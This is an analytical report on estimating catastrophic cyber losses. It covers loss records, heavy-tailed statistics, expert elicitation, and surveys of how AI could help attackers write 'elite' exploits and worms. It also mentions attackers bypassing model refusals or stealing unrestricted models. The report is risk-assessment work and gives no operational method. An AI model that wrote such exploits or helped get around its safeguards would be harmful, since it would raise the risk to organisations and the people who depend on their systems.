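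The recent rate could double if one of Johansmeyer's judgment calls is wrong. In 2023 thieves stole data from many organizations through a flaw in MOVEit, a program for transferring files. Published loss estimates of $9.9 billion to $15.8 billion come from multiplying the number of stolen records by a standard $165. Johansmeyer chose $1 billion instead, after insurers told him they believed the total was below that. His reasoning is good. At $165 a record, Wilton Re, a fairly small reinsurer, would have lost $198 million, nearly 80% of its life and health premiums for 2022. Had he kept the published range, the recent rate would be 12% a year. The older estimates are probably too high, because security firms and publishers gain from alarming numbers. If every estimate from before 2009 is double the true loss, four events fall below $10 billion and the long-run rate drops from 0.36 to 0.21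 events a year.

The 24 events together cost about $356 billion, or $13 billion a year. Marginal Revolution's *The Anatomy of Cyber Risk* (2026) quotes a study by Jamilov, Rey and Tahoun that puts the global cost of exposure to cyber risk at around $1 trillion a year. That back-of-the-envelope estimate is based on companies' earnings calls, share returns and option prices, so it may reflect investors' fears as well as firms' losses. If it is even roughly right, multi-victim catastrophes have so far made up one or two percent of the total. Because routine losses dominate the data, a model can easily fit ordinary incidents well and catastrophes badly.

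### What an empty record rules out

No event on the list reached $100 billion. Under a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, an event that has not happened in *n* years has a yearly probability below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence.

If the yearly probability of an event is *p*, the chance of *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that still leaves a 5% chance of such a run solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, *p* is close to 3/*n*. For 28 years, this rule gives 10.7% and the exact equation gives 10.1%.

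So the record is consistent with a $100 billion event every ten years on average, but also with a far smaller risk. The probability of 28 years without such an event is 75% if the yearly chance is 1%, and 97% if it is 0.1%. Someone who began by thinking these two chances equally likely should now put the odds at about 44 to 56, which is hardly a change. Lowering the upper limit to 1% would take about 300 years without an event.

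To break even, the $100 million program in the earlier example has to remove 0.1 percentage points of yearly risk, and past losses are not enough to show whether the risk is that large to begin with.

The rule of three applies only if the record contains no $100 billion event, which is slightly uncertain. SoBig or MyDoom would be one if it cost 40% more than estimated. Both estimates seem more likely to be too high than too low, but nobody can check.

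### Heavy tails

An analyst can use the smaller losses on record to predict the larger ones, but must assume how quickly losses become rarer as they grow. The usual assumption is that losses follow a Pareto distribution.

*chance that a loss exceeds x = (m/x)^α*

Here *m* is the smallest loss considered and α is the tail index. Losses ten times as large are a hundred times as rare when α is 2, ten times as rare when it is 1, and only five times as rare when it is 0.7. A low index means a heavy tail, in which a few events account for most of the total loss.

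The average loss is finite only if α is above 1. When that average is infinite, each loss can still be finite, but the running average of observed losses never settles, because now and then a new event rivals all the earlier ones combined. For comparison, Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022), in *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, put α between 1.2 and 2 for windstorms and floods and between 0.9 and 1.1 for earthquakes. They note that when α is 1 or less, reinsurers sell only limited cover, which keeps their own expected loss finite.

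The table applies the formula to Johansmeyer's events, starting from the two rates for losses of $10 billion or more. One index is 0.7, which represents a heavy tail, and the other is 1.24, which Dacorogna and colleagues estimated from French data.

| Starting rate and tail index | $100 billion or more, per year | $1 trillion or more, per year |
|---|---|---|
| All years since 1998, index 0.7 | 7.1% | 1.4% |
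| All years since 1998, index 1.24 | 2.1% | 0.12% |
| Since 2009, index 0.7 | 1.2% | 0.23% |
| Since 2009, index 1.24 | 0.34% | 0.02% |

All four estimates for $100 billion fall below the rule-of-three limit, and they differ by a factor of about 20. The estimates for $1 trillion differ by a factor of about 70. Neither index comes from events of this kind, so the table shows how sensitive the answer is and should not be used as a forecast.

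### Why studies disagree about the average loss

Eling, Ibragimov and Ning conclude in *Time dynamics of cyber risk* (2023) that cyber losses are "extremely heavy-tailed with infinite mean and variance in most cases". Dacorogna and colleagues conclude that the mean is most probably finite. The two teams disagree partly because they counted different things.

Eling and colleagues used three collections of incidents at organizations. Advisen, a US company, gathers reports from regulators, courts and the news. The SAS database holds publicly reported operating losses above $100,000, and the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse lists data breaches by the number of records exposed. Among malicious incidents in Advisen with a known cost, the mean cost is $17.8 million, more than 100 times the median of $150,000.

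The French data are complaints to the Gendarmerie, the police force that covers rural areas and the outskirts of cities. Dacorogna and colleagues had 208,037 complaints from July 2015 to April 2019, of which 60,985 stated a loss. Most came from individuals, and well over half concerned fraud. The mean loss was €3,477, about seven times the median of €522. The largest was €8.07 million, so estimating the risk of a $10 billion catastrophe from these data means extrapolating more than a thousandfold.

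Much of the remaining difference between estimates comes from the choice of method. Dacorogna and colleagues fitted one curve to all the losses at once, with an algorithm that picks the point where the tail begins, here about €10,000. This gave a tail index of 1.24, with a 95% range of 1.21 to 1.26. They also ran two standard methods on the same tail, which gave 1.04 (range 0.73 to 1.82) and 1.02 (range 0.97 to 1.08). Both ranges include values below 1, where the mean is infinite. They prefer 1.24 because the standard methods predict more very large losses than the data contain. That argument is fair, but it depends on the few largest complaints. The narrow range around 1.24 reflects only how much the result changes when they leave out a tenth of the data, not how much it changes with the method.

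The Hill estimator, the most widely used method, gives different results depending on where the tail is assumed to begin. It takes the largest losses, averages the logarithm of each one's ratio to the smallest of them, and inverts the average to get the tail index. For Johansmeyer's ten largest events, the smallest of which is NotPetya, the average is 0.79 and the index is 1.27, so the mean loss is finite. For all 24 events, the average is 1.91 and the index is 0.52, so the mean loss is infinite.

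Neither answer is clearly better. Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2023) explain in *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity* that too few losses make the estimate noisy, while too many bias it by including ordinary losses that don't follow the Pareto formula. With ten events, the margin of error is about 0.8 either way. Eling and colleagues had the same problem with far more data. For the number of accounts affected by malicious incidents, two reasonable ways of choosing where the Pareto tail starts gave indexes of 0.84 and 1.29.

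Peters and colleagues also question the largest reported losses, which may be rounded, only partly settled or wrong. Because a few of these losses can determine the index, the team tried estimators that discard some of the largest values. The index varied widely with the amount discarded, and the premium an insurer would need to charge ranged from affordable to prohibitive. A single published index may therefore be unreliable. But trimming can remove the catastrophic losses that an analyst wants to measure.

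### What the databases leave out

Most incidents never appear in any database with a loss figure. Peters and colleagues could use only 3,792 of roughly 132,000 Advisen events, fewer than 3%, because the rest lacked a loss figure or basic facts about the victim. Dacorogna and colleagues cite an estimate that the true number of ransomware cases in France is roughly 250 times the number of complaints.

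Losses missing from the database lower the estimated frequency. They distort the tail index only if the chance of being recorded depends on the size of the loss. If each tenfold increase in loss size doubles that chance, the recorded index is about 0.3 too low, and a true index of 1.1 appears as 0.8, which wrongly implies an infinite mean.

Eling and colleagues tested for this bias using US laws that require organizations to disclose breaches. If small incidents had been going unrecorded, recorded incidents should have become smaller once disclosure was required. They found no clear pattern when they compared the half-years before and after each state's law took effect. This is mildly reassuring, but the test covers only US incidents involving personal data, few of which have a dollar figure.

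Incidents also take years to appear in loss databases. In the Advisen data, an average of 182 days passed between an incident and its first notice, and another 836 days before the incident entered the database, so the latest years seem to show a decline. When Eling and colleagues corrected for the delay, they found that the number of malicious incidents had grown exponentially for two decades. A surge caused by AI in 2026 might not be fully visible in such a database until 2029.

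### The largest possible loss decides the average

The disputed index directly affects estimates of what hardening is worth. Real losses are finite, so an analyst who accepts an index below 1 has to set a ceiling, and the average loss then depends on that ceiling. The table gives the average loss, in billions of dollars, for Pareto losses that start at $1 billion.

| Largest possible loss | Index 0.7 | Index 1.24 |
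|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 7.2 | 3.5 |
| $1 trillion | 16.3 | 4.2 |
| $10 trillion | 34.7 | 4.6 |
| No limit | infinite | 5.2 |

The assumed maximum loss hardly affects the average loss when the tail index is 1.24, but when the index is 0.7, raising the maximum from $100 billion to $1 trillion more than doubles the average. A control that cuts the yearly chance of such an event by one percentage point is then worth $163 million a year instead of $72 million, even though the evidence about the control hasn't changed.

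Under the $1 trillion ceiling, events above $100 billion make up about 3% of events but 57% of the expected loss. Johansmeyer's list contains no event that large. More data on small incidents won't settle how much the largest events contribute, because that depends on what is physically and economically possible at the top of the range. Estimating it requires a model of how damage spreads, which scenario studies attempt to provide.

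### Scenarios and insurance prices

The best-known scenarios come from Lloyd's of London, the insurance market. Its 2015 study, as Johansmeyer recounts, put the cost of a cyberattack that blacks out the northeastern United States at between $243 billion and more than $1 trillion. Its 2023 study estimated that an attack on the global financial system would cost $3.5 trillion over five years, about ten times the combined cost of all 24 historical events.

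These figures estimate harm if the scenario happens, which is one of the three terms in the formula for expected loss. Johansmeyer gives them little credit because so little data exists that they rest almost entirely on extrapolation. They are still useful for setting the ceiling and for break-even tests. To break even, a $100 million program would have to cut the yearly chance of the $243 billion blackout by 0.04 percentage points, or that of the $3.5 trillion attack by 0.003 percentage points. The size of the harm does not help establish whether either event has a yearly chance that large.

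Insurance prices are evidence of another kind, because insurers and investors lose money if they set the probability too low. Investors in a catastrophe bond earn more than the safe rate of interest but lose their money if a defined disaster occurs. If a bond paid eight percentage points above the safe rate and a disaster would wipe it out, investors would break even, on average, at a yearly chance of about 8%. Investors normally want extra pay for bearing the risk, so the price gives a rough upper limit on their estimate of that chance.

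However, it limits only the losses that the contract covers. Cyber policies commonly exclude war and failures of public infrastructure, which are among the most likely causes of a $100 billion event. They also cap payouts. Eling and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 90% of cyber losses are uninsured. Dacorogna and colleagues put the world's cyber premiums at about $8 billion in 2020. The market has grown since, but at that size it could not have paid a $100 billion claim. Cyber insurance prices are therefore weak evidence about losses on that scale.

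Insurers' models also disagree with one another, even about an event that has already happened. After the CrowdStrike outage, published estimates of the insured loss ran from $300 million to $1.5 billion. One specialist firm put the total economic loss at $1.7 billion and another put it at $5.4 billion. The reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter found that commercial catastrophe models also disagree about hypothetical events, and that the insured company's revenue drives the disagreement even more for extreme losses than for average ones.

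### Whether AI breaks the series

Johansmeyer argues that past losses should limit how large we expect future ones to be. Of the $356 billion, 82% came from 1998 to 2004, and no event since 2009 has reached the list's average of $14.8 billion. He thinks that losses declined because computer systems and their defenses matured, and that 2017, the year of WannaCry and NotPetya, looks like the worst to expect in future. Losses in the worst year, 2003, were about $130 billion, compared with $320 billion from natural disasters in 2024. He concludes that economies can absorb such losses and that spending on recovery may be a better use of money than trying to prevent every attack.

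The comparison with natural disasters helps show scale, and the case for recovery would hold under most views of the risk. The claim about future extremes is weaker. By the rule of three, 28 years without a $100 billion event cannot exclude a yearly chance of several percent.

AI is a further reason for doubt, because past frequencies predict future ones only if the conditions that produced them persist. Florian Roth argues that skilled attackers used to be scarce and that AI agents are ending that scarcity. If he is right, past losses come from a period when few people could attack the best-defended systems, and even fewer wanted to.

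According to Eling and colleagues, malicious incidents grew exponentially for two decades, while the largest events in Johansmeyer's data became rarer. This may be because the growth was in thefts and extortion aimed at one organization at a time, while better default security made it harder for worms to spread. If AI mainly adds more thefts and extortion of this kind, the recent catastrophe rate of 6% a year may remain a fair guide. If it makes attacks more likely to succeed against systems that thousands of organizations depend on, that rate could be far too low.

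Waiting for catastrophes to show which is happening would take too long. If the yearly chance of a $10 billion event doubled from 6% to 12%, there would still be a 53% chance of five years without one, compared with 73% if it stayed at 6%. Somewhat smaller events would give an earlier signal. Of the seven events on Johansmeyer's list since 2009, four came in 2023 and 2024, and each of those cost less than $2 billion. One was the CrowdStrike accident, but in all four the damage spread through a single supplier to its many customers.

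## Expert judgment as a substitute for missing data

Past losses are consistent with a yearly chance of anywhere from well under 1% to several percent for a $100 billion cyber event, which is too wide a range for most funding decisions. Analysts who need a narrower range usually ask experts. Expert elicitation is a structured way to ask people who know a subject for probabilities or quantities and how uncertain they are about them. Without that structure, the answers are hard to combine and impossible to check.

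### From a question to a number

The analyst first words each question so that someone who knew every future fact could answer it without asking what it meant. For example, the analyst would ask "Will an attack stop the payments company from processing transactions for 24 hours in a row during 2027?" rather than "Will there be a catastrophic attack on payments next year?" Questions about money are harder to write. Published estimates of NotPetya's cost differ by a factor of 19, so a question about whether a worm will cost $10 billion also has to name the estimate that will decide the answer.

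To estimate a quantity, the analyst asks each expert for 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, which are the values that the expert thinks the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. For the length of a payments outage, an expert might give one day, four days and thirty days. If experts judged their own uncertainty well, the truth would lie between the outer two values nine times in ten, but most people's ranges are too narrow. To widen them, interviewers often ask for the extremes before the middle value, because people who start with a best guess tend to stay close to it.

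Many elicitations then let the experts learn from one another. In the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed during the Cold War, each expert answers alone, the organizer circulates all the answers and reasons without names, and everyone answers again. Anonymity keeps a famous panelist from dominating. The exchange also corrects misunderstandings, such as when one expert knows that the payments company's backup runs on the same cloud service as the main system. But the group can also converge confidently on a wrong answer, so a narrower spread in the last round doesn't show that the answers have improved.

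Finally, the analyst combines the experts' estimates, and the method used can matter more than the estimates themselves. Suppose five experts put the yearly chance of the $50 billion payments failure at 0.01%, 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.5% and 5%. Option B from the earlier example costs $10 million a year and removes a fifth of that risk.

| Way of combining | Yearly chance | Loss averted by Option B, per year |
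|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | $10 million |
| Geometric mean | 0.17% | $17 million |
| Ordinary average | 1.13% | $113 million |

If each expert is equally likely to be right, the ordinary average is the correct input for an expected loss. But one pessimist can determine almost all of that average. Here, the expert who said 5% contributes 1.00 of the 1.13 percentage points. The median ignores how extreme that expert's answer is, which protects against cranks but also discards a warning that might be correct. An analyst should at least report both.

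### Weighting experts by test questions

Equal weights give the best and worst judges on the panel the same influence. The best-known alternative is the classical model, which Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, set out in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*. Each expert answers the questions of interest and also test questions from the same field, to which only the analyst knows the answers. For a cyber panel, a test question might ask how many days half of a certain group of companies took to install a particular patch.

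An expert's three quantiles divide the possible answers into four bands. If the expert is well calibrated, 5% of the true values should fall below the lowest quantile, 45% in each of the two middle bands and 5% above the highest. The calibration score measures how far the observed shares, *s*, depart from these expected shares, *p*, over *N* questions.

*I = sum over the four bands of s × ln(s/p)*

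*calibration score = chance that a chi-square variable with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds 2 × N × I*

The chi-square distribution is the standard way to judge how far counts differ from their expected values by chance. Suppose an expert answers ten test questions, and the four bands contain 1, 3, 3 and 3 of the true values.

| Band | Expected count | Actual count | s × ln(s/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% quantile | 0.5 | 1 | 0.0693 |
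| 5% to 50% | 4.5 | 3 | −0.1216 |
| 50% to 95% | 4.5 | 3 | −0.1216 |
| Above the 95% quantile | 0.5 | 3 | 0.5375 |

The terms add up to 0.3636, and multiplying by 20 gives 7.27. A chi-square variable with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds 7.27 about 6% of the time, so a perfectly calibrated expert would do this badly by luck roughly that often.

Cooke's second score, for information, is higher for narrower distributions, because a well-calibrated estimate can still be too wide to be useful, such as one that an outage will last between a minute and a century. Each expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if their calibration falls below a cutoff. The analyst then averages the experts' distributions using these weights.

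In practice, an expert's weight depends mostly on calibration. Suppose there are two more experts, one with counts of 0, 5, 5 and 0 and a badly overconfident one with counts of 3, 2, 2 and 3. Their calibration scores are about 0.55 and 0.002. If all three experts have the same information score, the best-calibrated one gets 89% of the weight, the one in the table gets 10%, and the overconfident one gets almost none.

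Ten questions are little evidence for weighting experts so unequally. If one of the three values above the expert's 95% quantile had fallen in the band below it, the score would have been 0.31 instead of 0.06, and the expert's unnormalized weight would have been five times as large. The score is also the same for an expert who is too often surprised by high values and one who is equally often surprised by low values, though the first habit is much more dangerous when estimating catastrophic losses.

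### Whether performance weights beat equal weights

Performance weights almost always beat equal weights on the test questions used to set them, so a fair comparison sets the weights with some of the questions and checks them on the rest. Colson and Cooke did this in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017), using 33 studies that professionals had carried out since 2006. When 80% of the questions set the weights, performance weighting beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies. If the methods were equally good, the chance of a result this lopsided would be about 0.1%.

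The panels were scored on calibration multiplied by information. On the held-out questions, the performance-weighted panel had about 75% of the equally weighted panel's calibration score but was about twice as informative, so its advantage came from narrower ranges. Giving up some calibration for narrower ranges suits an engineer who needs a usable estimate of a corrosion rate, but it is a poor trade for someone concerned only with the top of the range, where a limit set too low could exclude the catastrophe.

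Critics also dispute the size of the advantage. In *Comment on Cooke's Classical Method* (2008), the decision analyst Robert Clemen removed one question at a time from earlier studies, reset the weights and tested them on the missing question. He reported no consistent gain over equal weights. Supporters reply that this test is unfair because dropping a question that an expert missed badly raises the expert's weight, and the test then applies that higher weight to the same question. The objection is sound, and it led later researchers to hold back larger groups of questions. Even so, Cooke and his colleagues have produced much of the favorable evidence, and nearly all of it concerns quantities that could eventually be measured.

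For catastrophic cyber losses, weighting experts equally seems the safer default. Test questions are still worth asking because they reveal which experts give ranges that are far too narrow.

### Asking about a worm that AI helps to write

The most detailed expert elicitation on a catastrophic cyber event concerns data-destroying worms like WannaCry and NotPetya. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates how much the danger from such worms would grow if AI let ordinary hackers do the hardest part of the work. Halstead and Righetti work at GovAI, an AI policy nonprofit, and ran their survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, which organizes forecasting tournaments.

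An exploit is code that uses a flaw in software to break into a computer. Halstead and Righetti call an exploit "elite" if it has four features:

- It needs no action by the victim, such as opening an email.
- It lets the attacker run any code on the machine from a distance.
- It gives the attacker an administrator's powers or higher.
- It works on more than 10 million systems.

The first two features let a worm spread by itself, the third lets it destroy backups as well as files, and the fourth gives it enough targets to cause serious damage.

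They argue that such exploits are the bottleneck for destructive worms. Analysts at the US National Security Agency reportedly spent nearly a year on one called EternalBlue. After a group of hackers leaked it in April 2017, North Korea and Russia launched WannaCry and NotPetya within eleven weeks. No other worm since 2009 has done comparable damage. But tens of thousands of professional hackers could also download the leaked code before most computer owners had installed the patch, and none launched a comparable worm. Either the remaining steps are hard too, or a few months was too little time.

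The survey compared a baseline scenario, with no further improvement in AI, to an uplift scenario. In the uplift scenario, a study at the end of 2025 finds that access to leading AI models lets 25% of individual professional hackers find the necessary flaws and write elite exploits with three months of full-time work. Respondents were to assume by default that anyone could download the models and that the models had no safeguards.

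Halstead and Righetti invited 33 people and paid participants about $700 each on average. In July and August 2025, 21 people responded, of whom 8 were cybersecurity experts and 13 were superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Two of the experts took a shorter version. In December 2025 and January 2026, 13 superforecasters and 4 experts responded. All respondents read a 16-page version of the report that left out the authors' own estimates. The authors had tested the wording twice on small groups, but they did not run a Delphi process, so respondents never saw one another's reasons.

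One part of the survey broke the risk down by asking respondents, for each of five classes of attacker, how likely it was that the class could write elite exploits, that it could complete the remaining steps, and that at least one member would launch a worm if able. The table gives the baseline median probabilities over a year for the first and last of these, in percent.

| Attacker | Can write elite exploits: authors / experts / superforecasters | Would launch a worm if able: authors / experts / superforecasters |
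|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 0 / 0 / 0 | 99 / 90 / 99 |
| Individual professional | 0.1 / 0 / 0.5 | 85 / 85 / 99 |
| Team of ten professionals | 6 / 1 / 25 | 4 / 60 / 90 |
| State team of 100 | 33 / 27 / 70 | 4 / 57 / 18 |
| State team of 1,000 | 95 / 94 / 95 | 3 / 35 / 5 |

All three groups agreed about the top and bottom of the capability column, where evidence exists, but disagreed widely about whether criminal teams and states would use a worm. Individual answers varied even more, with estimates of willingness ranging from near 0% to more than 60% for every class of attacker.

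Multiplying the medians for each class, including those for the remaining steps, and combining the classes gives a rough yearly chance of a major worm in the baseline. It is about 4% using the survey team's own figures, 38% using the experts' and 26% using the superforecasters'. There were two such worms in the 17 years from 2009 to 2025, or about 12% a year. Most of the experts' 38% comes from the strongest states, but since 1998 only one of those, Russia, has released a destructive worm on this scale. The survey team ran a simulation over the full range of answers, which is better than multiplying medians, but the rough calculation shows that the experts' separate answers don't fit the historical record.

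The other part of the survey asked for the totals directly.

| Median answer for 2026 | Experts, baseline | Experts, uplift | Superforecasters, baseline | Superforecasters, uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm costing $10 billion or more | about 12% | 41% | about 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms | $15 billion | $67 billion | $10 billion | $33 billion |

Estimates of how much uplift multiplies the risk agree better than estimates of the risk itself. Depending on the group and the question, uplift raises the risk by a factor of roughly three to five. Halstead and Righetti work from the separate components instead and find that uplift adds about $1 billion to $10 billion a year in expected damage from the first major worm, with 90% ranges that span one or two orders of magnitude.

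They reject the baseline totals in the last row as implausible, because past worms of this kind cost on the order of $1 billion a year. Part of the gap comes from how people handle tiny probabilities. The median expert gave a 0.095% chance to damage of between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. If $3 trillion stands for that bracket, this one answer adds about $3 billion a year, three times the historical average for all such worms. An expert who wrote 0.01% would have added $0.3 billion, and hardly anybody can tell these two probabilities apart by introspection.

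The panel also did not estimate the loss per worm for the model built from separate pieces. The authors assumed a range of $1 billion to $150 billion, taking the upper end from a Lloyd's scenario. The expert judgment in that model therefore covers only how often worms occur.

The uplift estimate also depends on a judgment about how likely individual professionals are to complete the steps other than the exploit. The median expert put this at roughly 0%, and Halstead and Righetti put it at 8%. If AI helped only with exploits, these hackers would still rarely produce a working worm. Halstead and Righetti think a model able to write elite exploits would probably also help with the other steps, since both depend on general coding skill. That is plausible, but testing models on exploits alone would not establish it.

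### What safeguards and a head start would be worth

The survey also asked how two policies would change the chance of a $10 billion worm, compared with releasing the model for anyone to download without safeguards. Under the first policy, developers keep the model on their own servers, train it to refuse requests for exploits and guard against tricks that get around the refusals. Under the second, four large software companies and three vetted groups of bug hunters get an unrestricted version four months before everyone else.

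The median expert and the median superforecaster expected both policies to reduce the risk. Respondents disagreed widely about how much, and some expected only a small effect. Many thought that safeguards would stop hobbyists and individual professionals, but that stronger groups would get around them or steal the model. Several doubted that a four-month head start was long enough, and some argued that the later open release would cancel most of its benefit. The paper's own estimate of patching times supports the doubt about the four months. It is that owners of widely used software install 90% of patches within two weeks to three months. If patching took three months, defenders would have one month to find the flaws and write the fixes.

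These answers give a risk reduction but no cost, so they can't be used to rank either policy against other ways of hardening. They do allow a break-even calculation. Suppose that safeguards cut the chance of a $10 billion worm by a fifth. That is a reduction of 8.2 percentage points on the median expert's uplift figure, worth at least $820 million a year, and 3 points on the median superforecaster's, worth at least $300 million a year. Both values assume that the AI capability exists. If there is only a 50% chance that it does, they fall to $410 million and $150 million.

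A funder would have to weigh this against the developer's lost sales, the cost of staff to vet users, and the useful security work that the model refuses to do. If these came to $200 million a year, safeguards would be worth their cost under the experts' estimates but not under the superforecasters'. Nobody asked the respondents about these costs, although security specialists could probably estimate the cost of the refused work better than the chance of a worm.

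### How the timing forecasts have fared

In the first wave, respondents also forecast when AI would reach the uplift scenario. The report's summary gives medians of 2031 for experts and 2029 for superforecasters. A later chapter gives 2032 and 2030, and both sets of dates look too late.

In early 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Claude Mythos, which Anthropic previewed in April, did so 181 times on the same flaws. Anthropic also reported that Mythos produced exploits for 18 of 21 recently disclosed flaws in the core of Windows, the first within 31 minutes of the patch's release. Halstead and Righetti write that both forecasts "now appear conservative".

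The authors do not say that the threshold has been crossed. None of the exploits Anthropic reported had all four elite features, and the closest one attacked FreeBSD, an operating system that runs on far fewer than 10 million machines. Anthropic's specialists obtained these results with large computing budgets, so the results are weak evidence of what a moderately skilled hacker could do. Developers had also not released any version without strong safeguards. But the authors find it hard to rule out that an unrestricted model at the level of Mythos would cross the threshold.

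The episode also exposes a flaw in the question. The uplift scenario requires a study that tests whether a quarter of professional hackers can write elite exploits with AI. If nobody runs that study, the forecast can never resolve, even after hackers have the capability.

An earlier arrival of uplift doesn't invalidate the rest of the survey, because the damage estimates are conditional on uplift. Readers can weight the two scenarios by their own probability that uplift has arrived. With the median expert's estimates, the chance of a $10 billion worm is about 13% if the probability of uplift is 5%, and about 26% if it is 50%. With the median superforecaster's estimates, the chance is about 5.5% and 10%, respectively.

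### A panel of 272 experts

A much larger panel gave a higher estimate for a worse event. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi survey of 272 experts from 37 countries, run between September and November 2025. Of these, 214 completed every round. The survey covered 24 risks from AI, and each expert rated only those within their own expertise. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, catastrophic, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy.

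For the category covering weapons and cyberattacks, the average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe was 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of 15% to 27.5%. It fell to 12% in a scenario where governments and organizations make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risk. Spread evenly over five years, the two figures are about 4.6% and 2.5% a year. The loss record can't rule out a 4.6% annual chance of an event of $100 billion or more, because it can't exclude anything below about 10%.

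The 21% estimate is hard to use for choosing what to harden because it covers biological, chemical and nuclear weapons as well as cyberattacks, and the experts didn't divide it among them. The scale also has a gap. "Severe" financial losses end at $10 billion and catastrophic ones start at $100 billion, so an expert who expected a worm to cause $50 billion in losses had no level to put it in.

The 9-point reduction is even less useful as evidence of value for money. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the efforts short, so each expert may have imagined a different package, and they did not ask what the measures would cost or which of them would work. The scenario also describes the efforts as cost-effective, so the result is not evidence that they are.

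The lowest estimates raise doubts about the highest. Even with mitigation, experts gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, including familiar harms such as discrimination. One explanation is that some of the harms on the scale are broad. Another is partition dependence, the tendency of people dividing points among listed categories to give some to every category. An even split across the five levels would put 20% on catastrophe.

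### Does a good panel make a good estimate?

The case for using expert estimates depends on three premises. One is that the experts know something relevant. The experts on the worm panel clearly knew something about how hard an exploit is to write, since prices, development times and known attacks all provide evidence. They had much less evidence about the intentions of criminal teams and states, so their answers varied more.

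Some of the agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks. Halstead and Righetti moved their capability estimates toward the panel's where their evidence was ambiguous, so agreement on those estimates is not independent confirmation. Respondents agreed that elite exploits are the bottleneck after reading a summary that presented them that way, and some of the experts had commented on drafts.

The next premise is that skill on questions with known answers carries over to events without precedent. Neither panel scored its members on test questions. The superforecasters earned their reputation on geopolitical questions that resolved within months or a few years. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on long-run risks to humanity, and it has since scored the short-range questions. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate, and both underestimated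 AI progress. Superforecasters gave a chance of about 2%, and experts about 9%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. This happened in July 2025.

The tournament didn't settle whether to believe experts or superforecasters about catastrophes. Experts gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge when discussing their own panel, and the two groups can't both be right. Their short-range scores were too similar to show which group to trust. The worm forecasts won't resolve the disagreement soon either. If 2026 ended without a $10 billion worm, the result would favor the superforecasters' baseline of 5% over the experts' 12% by odds of only about 1.08 to 1. The conditional forecasts can be scored only if their condition comes true.

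Both kinds of panelist have so far expected AI capabilities to arrive later than they did, so an analyst has reason to move forecasts of when attackers will gain a skill modestly earlier. This record gives no reason to raise estimates of how much damage attackers would then do, because nobody has yet checked the accuracy of panels' damage estimates.

The remaining premise is that the organizers did not, in effect, select the panel for its views. The worm study used experts who were available and easy to reach. Half were missing from the second wave, which left four, so the median is the average of the middle two answers. The Delphi panel is large enough that no single answer affects the result much, but it can still be biased. Saeri and colleagues could track invitations to 826 people, of whom 163 completed the survey. The other 109 participants came through a public self-nomination form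 and professional networks. People who worry about a risk are more likely to specialize in it and to fill in a long questionnaire about it.

Suppose the people who replied to the tracked invitations put the chance of catastrophe at 21%, and those who didn't would have said 5%. The average over everyone invited would be about 8%. The 5% is invented, but the organizers could replace it with a real figure by asking a random sample of nonrespondents a single question.

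## Estimating what AI adds to attackers

The worm study in the previous section estimated uplift at a factor of roughly three to five for one kind of attack. A funder choosing between systems needs a separate factor for each kind of attack, because uplift that was the same for all of them would not change the ranking of options.

AI can raise risk in four ways. More people may become able to attack, each attacker may attack more often, a larger share of attempts may succeed, and each success may do more harm.

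*expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm if it does*

The formula used so far combined attackers and attempts into one number. Separating them helps because newcomers and busier professionals threaten different systems. A model that lets amateurs break into badly defended firms adds many attackers but hardly changes the risk to a well-defended payments company. A model that speeds up state hackers adds few attackers but raises that company's risk much more. Because the four factors multiply, if AI raised each of them by 50%, the expected loss would be about five times the baseline.

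### Why a capability score is not a risk estimate

AI developers usually measure hacking capability by the share of test tasks a model solves, but the harm from a given level of skill also depends on the attackers and the defenses they face. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) argues that developers' safety frameworks set limits on capability, which is the source of the risk, rather than on the risk itself. It contrasts this with aviation, where the US regulator requires that failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely occur less than once per billion flight hours.

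A study by Rodriguez and colleagues helps explain why a model can be skilled at part of an attack without adding much harm. The team used more than 12,000 real incidents involving AI to choose typical attacks, then asked experts what share of an attacker's resources each step takes. The study calls any step that takes at least 10% of the total a bottleneck. If AI halves the resources needed for a step that takes 40% of the total, the whole attack takes 20% fewer resources. Halving the resources for a step that takes 2% saves only 1%, however well the model scores on that step.

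### From benchmark scores to dollars

The most detailed attempt to estimate losses from capability scores comes from SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies a six-step method to nine kinds of attack.

They first built scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method, then dropped those that were unrealistic, rare, nearly identical to others or unlikely to gain from AI. The nine that remained range from an amateur who redirects a company's invoices to a top state unit that steals weapons designs. The example used here is one of the nine, in which a group of about ten professional criminals steals and encrypts the files of firms with 75 to 250 employees and demands a ransom.

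The team next divided the attack into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics, and kept the 11 tactics whose failure would end this attack. The attack's chance of success is the product of the stages' probabilities, each of which assumes that the stage before it succeeded.

*chance of success = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2, given stage 1) × P(stage 3, given stage 2) × …*

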